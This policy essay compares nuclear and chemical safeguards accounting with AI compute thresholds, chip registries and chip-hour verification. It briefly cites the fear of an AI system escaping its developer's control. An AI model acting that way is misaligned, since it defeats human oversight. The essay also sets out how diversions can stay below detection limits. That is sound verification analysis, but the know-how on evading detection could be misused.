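The list of nuclear materials is much shorter, and the duty to account for them applies even to amounts too small for a bomb. Where a state's whole nuclear programme is under safeguards, the safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA glossary defines a separate figure, the significant quantity, as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, equivalent to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment or 125 kg at 20%. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and for natural uranium the glossary gives a round 10 tonnes.

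These amounts allow for material that a bomb maker would lose in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. They also change abruptly at 20% enrichment, the line between direct use and indirect use material, so a given amount of uranium-235 counts as three times as many significant quantities just above the line as just below it. Enrichment rises smoothly, so the line is partly a convention.

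A state can lawfully hold more than a significant quantity, even tonnes of plutonium, under safeguards. Inspectors use the figure to plan their work at a plant, so that at the end of each accounting period they can conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA classed a discrepancy of that size in a plant's records as a possible anomaly.

The agency needs to detect a diversion before the bomb is finished, so it also has to know how quickly to act. It starts from the conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The agency makes this estimate deliberately pessimistic by assuming that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its methods and has finished the rest of the device. The 2001 glossary then set goals for how soon inspectors should be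 able to detect the loss of a significant quantity.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds or mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

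The agency allowed itself more time for detection where it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It has since moved towards a separate plan for each state, but the 2022 glossary keeps the same significant quantities and still uses the time available for detection as a guide to how often inspectors should visit.

### Are the nuclear figures too high?

Some critics think the quantities are too large and the times too long. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traced the figures to 1977, when an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed them to the agency as provisional guidelines. He had worked on an earlier study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. That study argued that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were technically indefensible and should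 be reduced by a factor of about eight. If the study is right, a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

A lower figure has some official support. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore also corrects the common misreading that the significant quantity is the least material from which anyone could build a bomb. It was never meant to be a minimum, and the agency has to choose which adversary to plan for, so showing that a skilled weapons programme could manage with less does not by itself show that the IAEA made a mistake.

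Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. Because the IAEA is chronically short of money, he expects this would start a political fight among member states. By the same reasoning, Cochran's eightfold cut would need a very different inspectorate. Cost and politics are probably bigger reasons than physics that provisional numbers from the 1970s are still in use. Moore still calls the difference between 8 kg and 4 kg an arguable "hole" in the system, which governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

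Cochran's complaint about timing is harder to answer. He accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, which he checked against the last weeks of work on the Hiroshima bomb, but asks why the detection goal is a month. A state that began the day after an inspection could in theory have its components ready before the next one. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because member states resisted them and resources were short. He thinks even perfect inspections would leave little time for diplomacy, since ten days is not enough for the staff to report to the IAEA's board and the board to go to the UN Security Council.

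Safeguards can still deter diversion, which the IAEA's model agreement aims to do "by the risk of early detection". A government that expects to be exposed within a month or two may decide not to try, even if nobody could stop it in time. Deterrence is weaker than prevention, and it depends on the state caring about being caught.

The IAEA's "effective kilogram" multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg at 5% counts as a quarter of a kilogram and 100 kg at 90% counts as 81. AI regulators might find a similar unit useful, but they have no agreed way to weight training compute by quality. An operation spent training a chess program counts as much as one spent training a model that can find flaws in banking software.

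### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have set their compute thresholds in FLOP, and they write them as powers of ten because the numbers are so large. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer then has to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can try to show that its model does not belong in the category. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give 10^23 FLOP as a rough marker of which models count as general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties, mainly documentation.

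In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California and New York both used the 10^26 threshold in laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

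All of these thresholds trigger paperwork or safety duties, and it is legal to cross one, or to own a model that did, as long as those duties are met. They resemble the declaration levels in the chemical table much more than the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that the European and American thresholds all ignore inference, so they impose no duties on a modest model run at enormous scale. He would keep training thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but thinks they cannot be a complete system of regulation.

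The compute thresholds have a weaker basis than the 8 kg figure for plutonium, because no physical law ties an amount of training compute to danger. When Biden signed the order, 10^26 operations was above any publicly known training run, so the figure mostly meant "larger than anything so far". It is a sensible way to choose which developers to ask for information, but a poor basis for saying that a model just under the line is safe.

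### A threshold that bans

The much lower limits come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the proposal that Barnett's regime builds on and that Barnett co-wrote. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, think AI far more capable than people would probably be impossible to control with current methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it until that changes.

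The draft agreement bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the level at which European law begins to require special safety work and a hundredth of the American threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval and are monitored, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Outside monitored sites, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

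It would also forbid training runs of a size that developers have already carried out many times. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 x 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 x 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can download both models.

They give two main reasons for going so low. First, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they regard setting a threshold too high as far worse than setting it too low. Second, they expect a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a more capable model by the time any agreement takes effect than it did in 2025. The argument is sound if one shares their view of the stakes. Somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who expects great medical benefits from larger models, would weigh the two errors differently and pick a higher number, and facts about the chips could not settle the disagreement. The draft lets governments change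 the thresholds during the negotiations and afterwards.

### What 10,000 chips can do, and what 16 can

Whether such limits can hold depends on how fast chips compute. Suppose that one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at a precision commonly used for training, but averages 40% of this because chips spend much of a large run waiting for data and for one another.

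If each chip does 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, ten thousand chips do 4 x 10^18 a second and take 2.5 x 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen chips do 6.4 x 10^15 a second, or about 2 x 10^23 FLOP in a year of about 3.2 x 10^7 seconds.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it brings | 10,000 chips take | 16 chips take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (draft agreement) | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes | 18 days |
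| 10^24 (draft agreement) | Ban | 3 days | 5 years |
| 10^25 (EU) | Safety testing and reporting | 29 days | 50 years |
| 10^26 (revoked US order, California, New York) | Reporting or publication | 290 days | 500 years |

These times depend on the assumptions, and doubling the effective speed would halve them all, but the gaps between them are wide enough to support some conclusions. An owner of 10,000 chips would need most of a year to cross the American threshold, which gives a regulator time to notice. The same owner could break the draft agreement's ban at 10^24 in a few days. That ban therefore cannot rely on outsiders spotting a run in progress, which is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors at every large site from the beginning.

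The 16-chip limit protects the ban quite well. A small unmonitored cluster would have to run continuously for five years to reach 10^24, by which time its owner might prefer to buy newer hardware, which the limit counts by performance. The limit does much less for the approval rule, since the same cluster would pass 10^22 in under three weeks. Between those two levels, the agreement would depend on people asking permission, or on others reporting those who don't. This gap may be acceptable because the draft focuses mainly on the largest models, but it would be much more serious for a government worried about small models trained for one harmful purpose.

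### What a general purpose criterion for AI would have to say

If the OPCW's members have set the threshold for thiodiglycol too high, they lose some information, but a poisoner who stays under it still has a chemical weapon under the convention's general purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical or precursor intended for a prohibited purpose. No compute law has such a criterion, so if the European Union has set its threshold of 10^25 operations too high, a developer with a dangerous model trained with 10^24 may owe no special duties.

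Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, so officials can correct for the threshold case by case. But designation only brings the same testing and reporting duties that apply to models above it. The Act separately prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, whatever the size of the system. The research limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover some of what a FLOP limit misses, but not a dangerous model whose developer had kept within the rules.

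A rule modelled on Article II might prohibit any AI model able to cause mass harm, however little compute went into it, as well as compute and data held to make or run such a model. It would make an exception for permitted purposes, as long as the model's abilities and the scale at which its holder runs it fit the purpose.

Drafters would have to define "able to cause mass harm" as firmly as "toxic". A laboratory can measure a chemical's effect on living tissue, and the result stays the same, but a model's abilities change with its instructions, the software tools its user connects to it and any further training. Drafters would have to name particular abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and specify how testers should look for them, including in models whose owners have removed the safeguards.

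A list of permitted purposes would be easy to write, but it would exclude almost nobody. The same general model can write software, tutor children and search for drugs, so nearly every holder could truthfully name a lawful use. The controls would therefore depend mostly on testing whether the model fits the purpose. A bank does not need its customer-service assistant to be able to design pathogens, and one that insisted on keeping such a model could fairly be asked why. Quantity is harder to judge, because counting copies of a model would prove little. The compute available for running it is probably a better measure. A laboratory that studies a dangerous model on a few isolated chips is in a different position from a company able to run thousands of copies at once.

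The rule would also have trouble with the danger that Scher and colleagues fear most, a system that escapes its developer's control, because the developer might have entirely peaceful aims and be able to prove it. The chemical negotiators could base their criterion on purpose because mustard gas has no aims of its own, so the danger of a deliberate attack comes from the people who hold it. For an AI system that might cause harm against its owner's wishes, drafters would need something closer to the Schedule 1 rules, which cap what a state may hold even for an approved purpose. They would have to forbid models above a stated level of ability, whatever the holder intends. But testers can measure that ability only after someone has built the model.

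## Declaring stocks and balancing the books

A threshold is only useful if somebody knows how much of the input each holder has. For uranium and plutonium, that knowledge comes from nuclear material accountancy, which works like a shopkeeper's yearly stocktake. The shopkeeper counts her stock in January, adds the year's deliveries and subtracts the sales to work out how much she should have the following January. If she finds less, somebody has stolen, broken or miscounted some of the stock.

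### The material balance

Take a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Suppose it starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg inside used fuel and ships out 7,900 kg. According to its books, it should now hold 400 kg. The operator clears as much material as possible out of the equipment, measures everything on the site and finds 370 kg. The 30 kg gap is the material unaccounted for:

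material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts and shipments here cover every recorded gain or loss, including plutonium that leaves in waste and the small amount that decays. The result can be negative, which means the operator measured more than the books show.

The operator keeps these books. Inspectors check them by comparing the plant's records with the government's reports, counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. The agency also matches shipments leaving one site with receipts at the next, and twice a year it sends governments a statement of the results.

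At most reactors the books should balance exactly. The fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can identify individually, and according to the IAEA glossary any gap in the account points to a problem, even if it is only a clerical mistake. At plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, the books almost never balance, because powder sticks to the walls of equipment and settles in cracks, some plutonium ends up in waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error.

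The glossary gives the expected error for each kind of plant as a standard deviation, so about two-thirds of an honest plant's results should fall within one standard deviation of zero. The expected error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for separating plutonium, 4% for a store of scrap and 25% for a store of waste.

### What a 1% error can hide

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium, each year. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how small a theft inspectors could detect at a plant of this size. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, returned to the question in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

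With an error of 1%, one standard deviation is 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the books will often be out by tens of kilograms, so inspectors must decide how large a gap should set off an alarm. By convention, they accept a false alarm in 5% of balances where nothing is missing. If the errors are normally distributed, the alarm threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg.

A thief who took exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.65 standard deviations. The detection limit is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Miller's figure for Rokkasho was 246 kg, which matches the formula for a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.

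If somebody took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. Inspectors could lower the alarm level enough to have a 95% chance of catching that loss, but the alarm would then go off in 94 of every 100 years in which nothing was missing.

Lyman thinks the 5% limit on false alarms has been too cautious since the attacks of September 2001, because people now put up with needless searches at airports. But a false alarm at a nuclear plant may do more harm than one at an airport, because it casts suspicion on a government. Accepting more false alarms would not help much anyway, since at a 20% rate the detection limit at this plant would still be about 200 kg. Only smaller measurement errors or smaller material balances can bring it down to a few kilograms.

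| Error in the yearly balance | One standard deviation | Alarm level | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 132 kg | 264 kg |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 40 kg | 79 kg |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 13 kg | 26 kg |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 4 kg | 8 kg |

The IAEA once used the same formula to set itself a goal that plants could meet. Lyman notes that the IAEA had dropped this goal from its inspection criteria by 1991. Some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but he suspects that the change hid an embarrassing number.

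### Smaller errors and more frequent balances

James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for reprocessing, agreed with Miller that the system then in use did not work. But in a 1990 article in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society*, he argued that it could be made to work and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political. The agency was still accepting a goal of 250 kg for a plant of this size, based on instruments from the late 1960s. Lovett thought an error of about 0.3% was already realistic. He reported that the IAEA had decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the goal because it thought this would penalise operators for measuring well.

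The IAEA set the 1% figure in the 1970s as one that plants could achieve in normal operation, and it was still in the agency's glossary in 2022. Good operators may do better, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence that measurement hardly improved, though Lyman treated its survival to 2001 as perhaps the best sign of this.

More frequent balances would help even without better instruments. In one week the plant handles about 154 kg, so a 1% error is about 1.5 kg, and the detection limit falls to roughly 5 kg. Miller made the same point about a sudden theft. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so an operator who did it every week would have no time left to process fuel.

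Near-real-time accountancy gets around this problem. The operator leaves the plant running and estimates its contents every few days from the volume and concentration of the liquid in its storage tanks, which hold most of the plutonium at any moment. Lovett cited an estimate that this could reveal a loss of 18 kg within a week, or 24 kg spread over a year, even with a 1% error. He expected smaller errors to lower the detection limit to 8 kg, though he admitted that his extrapolation was not strictly correct.

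Frequent balances also bring more false alarms. Weekly balances, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce two or three a year. A thief could also take 150 g a week without any single balance showing it. Statisticians therefore look for a change in the trend across many balances. Lovett worried that the test most statisticians favoured might be too sensitive.

### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to remeasure. After measuring a drum of plutonium powder, they can close it with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it. On their next visit they check the seal instead of the contents. Some seals are loops of wire with a unique number and pattern. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs every opening. Cameras record the storeroom while the inspectors are away.

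These devices work well for material that stays still. They help less where plutonium flows through a plant's pipes and tanks, which is where the measurement errors arise. A broken seal also does not prove that anyone took anything, so inspectors measure the material again, with the same errors as before. The devices still make some explanations for a gap less likely. A gap of 50 kg is less worrying if the inspectors have good footage of every exit.

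All of this depends on the operator's help. According to Lyman, members of the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho called "open and full cooperation between all parties" the most important factor in their success. He objects that safeguards matter most where a government is not cooperating. The IAEA also had to share its on-site laboratory there with the operator, which saved money but made tampering more plausible.

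### Plants where the books did not balance

In 1994 outsiders learned that a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed the plutonium powder was stuck inside the equipment and had built an instrument to measure it there, but the instrument's error of about 15% was too large to rule out the loss of 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the equipment cut open, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, made the dispute public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the unaccounted-for amount was under 10 kg.

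A separate plant at Tokai, which reprocessed used fuel, had a larger gap. Japan admitted in 2003 that it had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the fuel should have contained, nearly 3% of the total. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubted that anyone could know such figures so precisely. The explanation may be right, but Japan gave it 26 years after the plant opened.

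In Britain, an audit published in February 2005 recorded 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels, replied that the figure did not mean any material had left the site, and that its methods were internationally approved. By the reasoning above, this was a fair reply, since a gap of that size does not prove on its own that material had left, but the books could not rule out that possibility either.

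A few months later, the public learned that a broken pipe at the company's Thorp reprocessing plant, on the same site, had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. In 2001 the company's staff and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational", yet the leak went unnoticed for eight months. The company later said that the accounting system was not designed to track material so closely.

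Lyman counts Thorp as a failure of accountancy. The 190 kg loss was found after eight months, far short of the goal of detecting 8 kg within one month. On the other hand, safeguards staff were the first to notice the discrepancy, while several safety instruments were broken, and the loss was smaller than the 264 kg in the worked case. In 2014 a University of Texas group announced a study that similarly found that the IAEA still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material from such plants in time (Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014)).

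None of these gaps turned out to be a theft, but inspectors could not establish this from the books, and each case took years of cleaning, reanalysis and argument to settle. The problem is confined to plants that process loose material. These are far fewer than reactors, but they are where a government would find plutonium already separated from used fuel.

### Chemicals: declarations without a balance

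Chemical weapons inspectors work from the yearly declarations of past and expected activities that governments make under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). They have no equivalent of material unaccounted for. By the end of 2024, 80 governments had declared 5,502 sites, of which 4,617 made only unscheduled organic chemicals (OPCW, 2025). Of the 102 governments that reported on their past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline.

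These reports cover production, processing, consumption and trade, but for most chemicals they leave out stocks. An ink maker might buy 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor used in inks, and report that it consumed 12. The other three tonnes should be in its storeroom, along with whatever was there at the start of the year. The company does not have to declare either quantity, so the OPCW cannot calculate how much should be there at the end of the year. Declarations for Schedule 3 chemicals are even less precise, because manufacturers report their output in broad ranges. The main exception is Schedule 1, for which a country's main facility reports what it made, received, used and shipped, and what it still had at the end of the year.

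Closing a balance for the other schedules would be expensive and might not reveal much. Companies traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals between countries in 2023. A 1% error in this trade alone would be about 5,700 tonnes, enough to hide a large weapons programme. Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since errors grow with the amount a plant handles while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. Chemical reactions add uncertainty because yields vary and some of the input ends up in by-products.

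### Why the two ends of a shipment disagree

Trade is the only area where the OPCW can compare two records of the same event. Each government reports how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to each country, and how much it imported. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes two kinds of mismatch in *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). In one, the exporting country declares an amount above the threshold and the importing country declares nothing. In the other, both countries declare the trade, but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

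Mismatches are normal. The declarations for 2023 covered 1,613 transfers, of which 807 were above the threshold. The two sides disagreed on 567 of those 807 (70%), and these mismatches involved 89 countries. For 2019, they disagreed on 581 of 817 transfers (71%).

The OPCW's annual report counts these cases without sorting them by cause, but governments clearly don't all count in the same way. According to the WTO, the Convention's members have adopted guidelines to harmonise how they report imports and exports and so reduce the mismatches. Several differences could produce one without any wrongdoing:

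- The United Kingdom applies no minimum quantity when it declares these chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). A trading partner that leaves out small consignments will report a lower total.
- A cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January belongs to a different year at each end.
- Goods that pass through a trading hub may have one country of origin in the importer's records and another in the exporter's.
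- One government may count a chemical sold in a mixture that the other leaves out.
- Governments may report Schedule 3 totals in kilotonnes. Rounding to the nearest kilotonne can create a gap of hundreds of tonnes, when the threshold is 30.

Some importers probably also fail to report at all, because they don't know that the chemical is on a schedule.

The OPCW has tried to solve the problem with better instructions. Its *Declarations Handbook* (2013) included examples of common mistakes and an annex on resolving mismatches, and the revised *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) expanded that guidance. The share of mismatches has barely changed since 2019, so unclear instructions are probably not the main cause.

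A government with a secret programme might leave its imports out of its declaration, so a diverted cargo could show up as a mismatch. But if seven in ten large transfers look suspicious, officials have little reason to investigate any particular one. Nuclear inspectors set their alarm threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, whereas chemical officials work with a threshold they never chose.

Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match much better. Governments declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver reported 28 of them. Some of the improvement comes from the size of the trade, since the shipments are small and few people are allowed to handle the chemicals. But governments also have to report each Schedule 1 transfer individually, generally in advance, while for the other schedules they report national totals after the year has ended. When two totals disagree, someone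 has to work out which of many shipments caused the discrepancy.

### Counting chips

For accounting purposes, AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than plutonium powder. They are separate objects that can be counted exactly, whereas powder has to be measured, with some error, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes. If a chip is unaccounted for, there has been a mistake, a theft or an unreported sale.

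An early proposal for a chip registry appeared in the magazine Asterisk. Its writer, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced AI chips, and that manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. Officials would record that number and the chip's owner, and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, broke or went out of service. A government agency would most likely keep the registry, though an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it.

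To be useful for thresholds, the registry would also need to record where each chip is installed and which model it is, since newer chips compute faster. Officials could avoid the chemical regime's trouble with mismatches by having the buyer and seller confirm the same entry, with the same serial numbers, at each sale, so that any disagreement would be about particular chips.

The registry would still depend on people reporting honestly what is in their racks, so somebody has to check, at least occasionally, that the numbers in it belong to real, working chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Cameras are used in roughly the same way to monitor sealed drums of plutonium. Remote checks of a chip's location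 might eventually replace some of the visits.

### Accounting for what the chips did

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they had computed, because training uses up the chips' time. Chip-hours are a flow and cannot be stored, so an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. If a company is short of chip-hours at the end of the year, there is no missing stock for inspectors to look for.

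Under the Asterisk proposal, anyone with a large number of chips would register a training run in advance, describing the model, the safety measures and the tests they planned. The developer, the data centre or both could file. If both did, officials would have two records to compare.

Scher and Thiergart describe something closer to a material balance. The data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would verify as much of that record as they could. The owner would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours, the closest equivalent to material unaccounted for, were too few for a forbidden run.

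Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each chip does 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip-hour is then about 1.4 x 10^18 FLOP. In a year, 10,000 chips supply 87.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors could explain 99% of those hours, the remaining 1% would still come to about 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP, more than the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| Chips at the site | Computation in 1% of a year's chip-hours | Threshold that it exceeds |
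|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP | Draft agreement's ban (10^24) |
| 100,000 | 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP | EU duties (10^25) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP | California and New York duties (10^26) |

As with plutonium, the same percentage error in the records can hide more as the site grows. Bookkeepers would notice 10,000 chips being used for the 290 days needed to reach 10^26 FLOP, but the same chips would reach the 10^24 ban threshold in about three days, so enforcing the ban needs far better records. This calculation assumes that chips run at 40% of their top speed, and inspectors would have to assume a higher figure because a cheat might run them more efficiently.

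Chip-hours may be harder to account for than plutonium in one respect. Inspectors who doubt a measurement of plutonium can weigh it again, but they can check past computing only through whatever records the chips or their owners kept. The owner also has a motive to describe a forbidden run as something else.

### From the factory to the data centre

A registry needs an opening stock. Scher and Thiergart would establish it either from owners' reports, checked by inspection, or by monitoring chips as they leave the factory. Starting at the factories is easier because there are so few of them. Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, since hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

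Factory records would not cover chips that companies had already sold, so officials would have to compare past output with the chips they could find in data centres. Outsiders can currently do this only roughly. Manufacturers know how many chips they have made, but the chips often reach users through server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Some owners announce the size of their largest clusters, while others publish nothing. Lists of big data centres are of limited help, because nobody can tell how many AI chips a building contains from its electricity supply alone.

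The two totals would have to match closely. Suppose factories had shipped a million chips of the speed assumed above and inspectors had located 950,000. The missing 50,000 might be in small offices, in warehouses or on the scrap heap. If gathered in one place, they could pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and reach 10^26 in 58 days. Officials could narrow the gap by requiring proof whenever an owner retired a chip, and by refusing repairs or software updates to unregistered chips. They would still begin with an unexplained remainder of chips that left the factory before record-keeping began.

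## Looking for undeclared material: nuclear and chemical inspection

Balanced accounts show that the material a government declared is still there, but they cannot reveal material it never declared. Inspectors therefore check both that a declaration is correct, meaning the listed items exist in the stated amounts, and that it is complete, meaning the government has left nothing out.

Suppose a government declares ten drums of plutonium powder. To check that the declaration is correct, inspectors go to the storeroom, count the drums and measure their contents. To check that it is complete, they would have to establish that there is no eleventh drum anywhere in the country, without knowing where to look. Even finding a hundred empty warehouses would not prove that. In practice, inspectors look for traces that a hidden stock might leave, or for records that contradict each other.

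### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the fuel for its research reactors and found none missing. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment and bomb design, and engineers were building two large enrichment plants elsewhere. The agency did not detect the programme, which employed thousands of people.

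The inspectors had done what their agreement required. They had routine access only to agreed points in places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The agreement also allowed special inspections at other places, but the agency needed grounds to request one, and it had little information about undeclared sites on which to base a request.

This changed only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. American satellite images and an Iraqi defector helped them decide where to look. In June they caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying enrichment equipment and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September another team found papers describing the weapons work and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The agency eventually concluded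 that Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material itself.

Iraq had also planned to divert material that the agency was checking. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and correctly found that none was missing. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped the work. The agency learned of the plan only in 1995, after the official who had run Iraq's weapons programmes fled to Jordan.

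### North Korea's plutonium history

Inspectors did better at first in North Korea, whose safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations over about three years, but North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented as its product.

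These results proved that the declaration was false but did not show how much plutonium it left out. The amount could have been a few grams or, by American estimates, enough for one or two bombs. To find out, the agency wanted to examine two sites that it believed held waste from the undeclared work. The United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of them, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

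A 1994 agreement with the United States persuaded North Korea to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and freeze its nuclear plants, but inspectors never got to check its earlier nuclear activity. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had caught the false declaration within months, but it had no way to make the government open two more sites to inspectors.

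### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen safeguards. Its existing agreements allowed some of the measures, including environmental sampling, like the wipes from Yongbyon, wherever inspectors were entitled to go. Enrichment plants shed tiny particles, and the mix of uranium isotopes in a single particle can show how far the uranium was enriched.

Other measures needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state may sign. The ordinary agreement concerns nuclear material. Under the protocol, a government must also report fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. If Iraq had been under such a protocol, it would have had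 to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and an inspector could have gone to look.

Under the access rules, inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At other places they may take samples to resolve a question about the declaration. The government may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit, but it must offer another way to answer the question.

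The protocol's declarations are useful even before inspectors travel, because analysts can compare them. If one country reports exporting centrifuge parts and the buyer declares no enrichment work, analysts have reason to ask about the mismatch. In 2004, after its own protocol took effect, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without reporting it and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The quantities were trivial, but the case suggests that a government may choose to disclose past undeclared work when it expects inspectors to find it.

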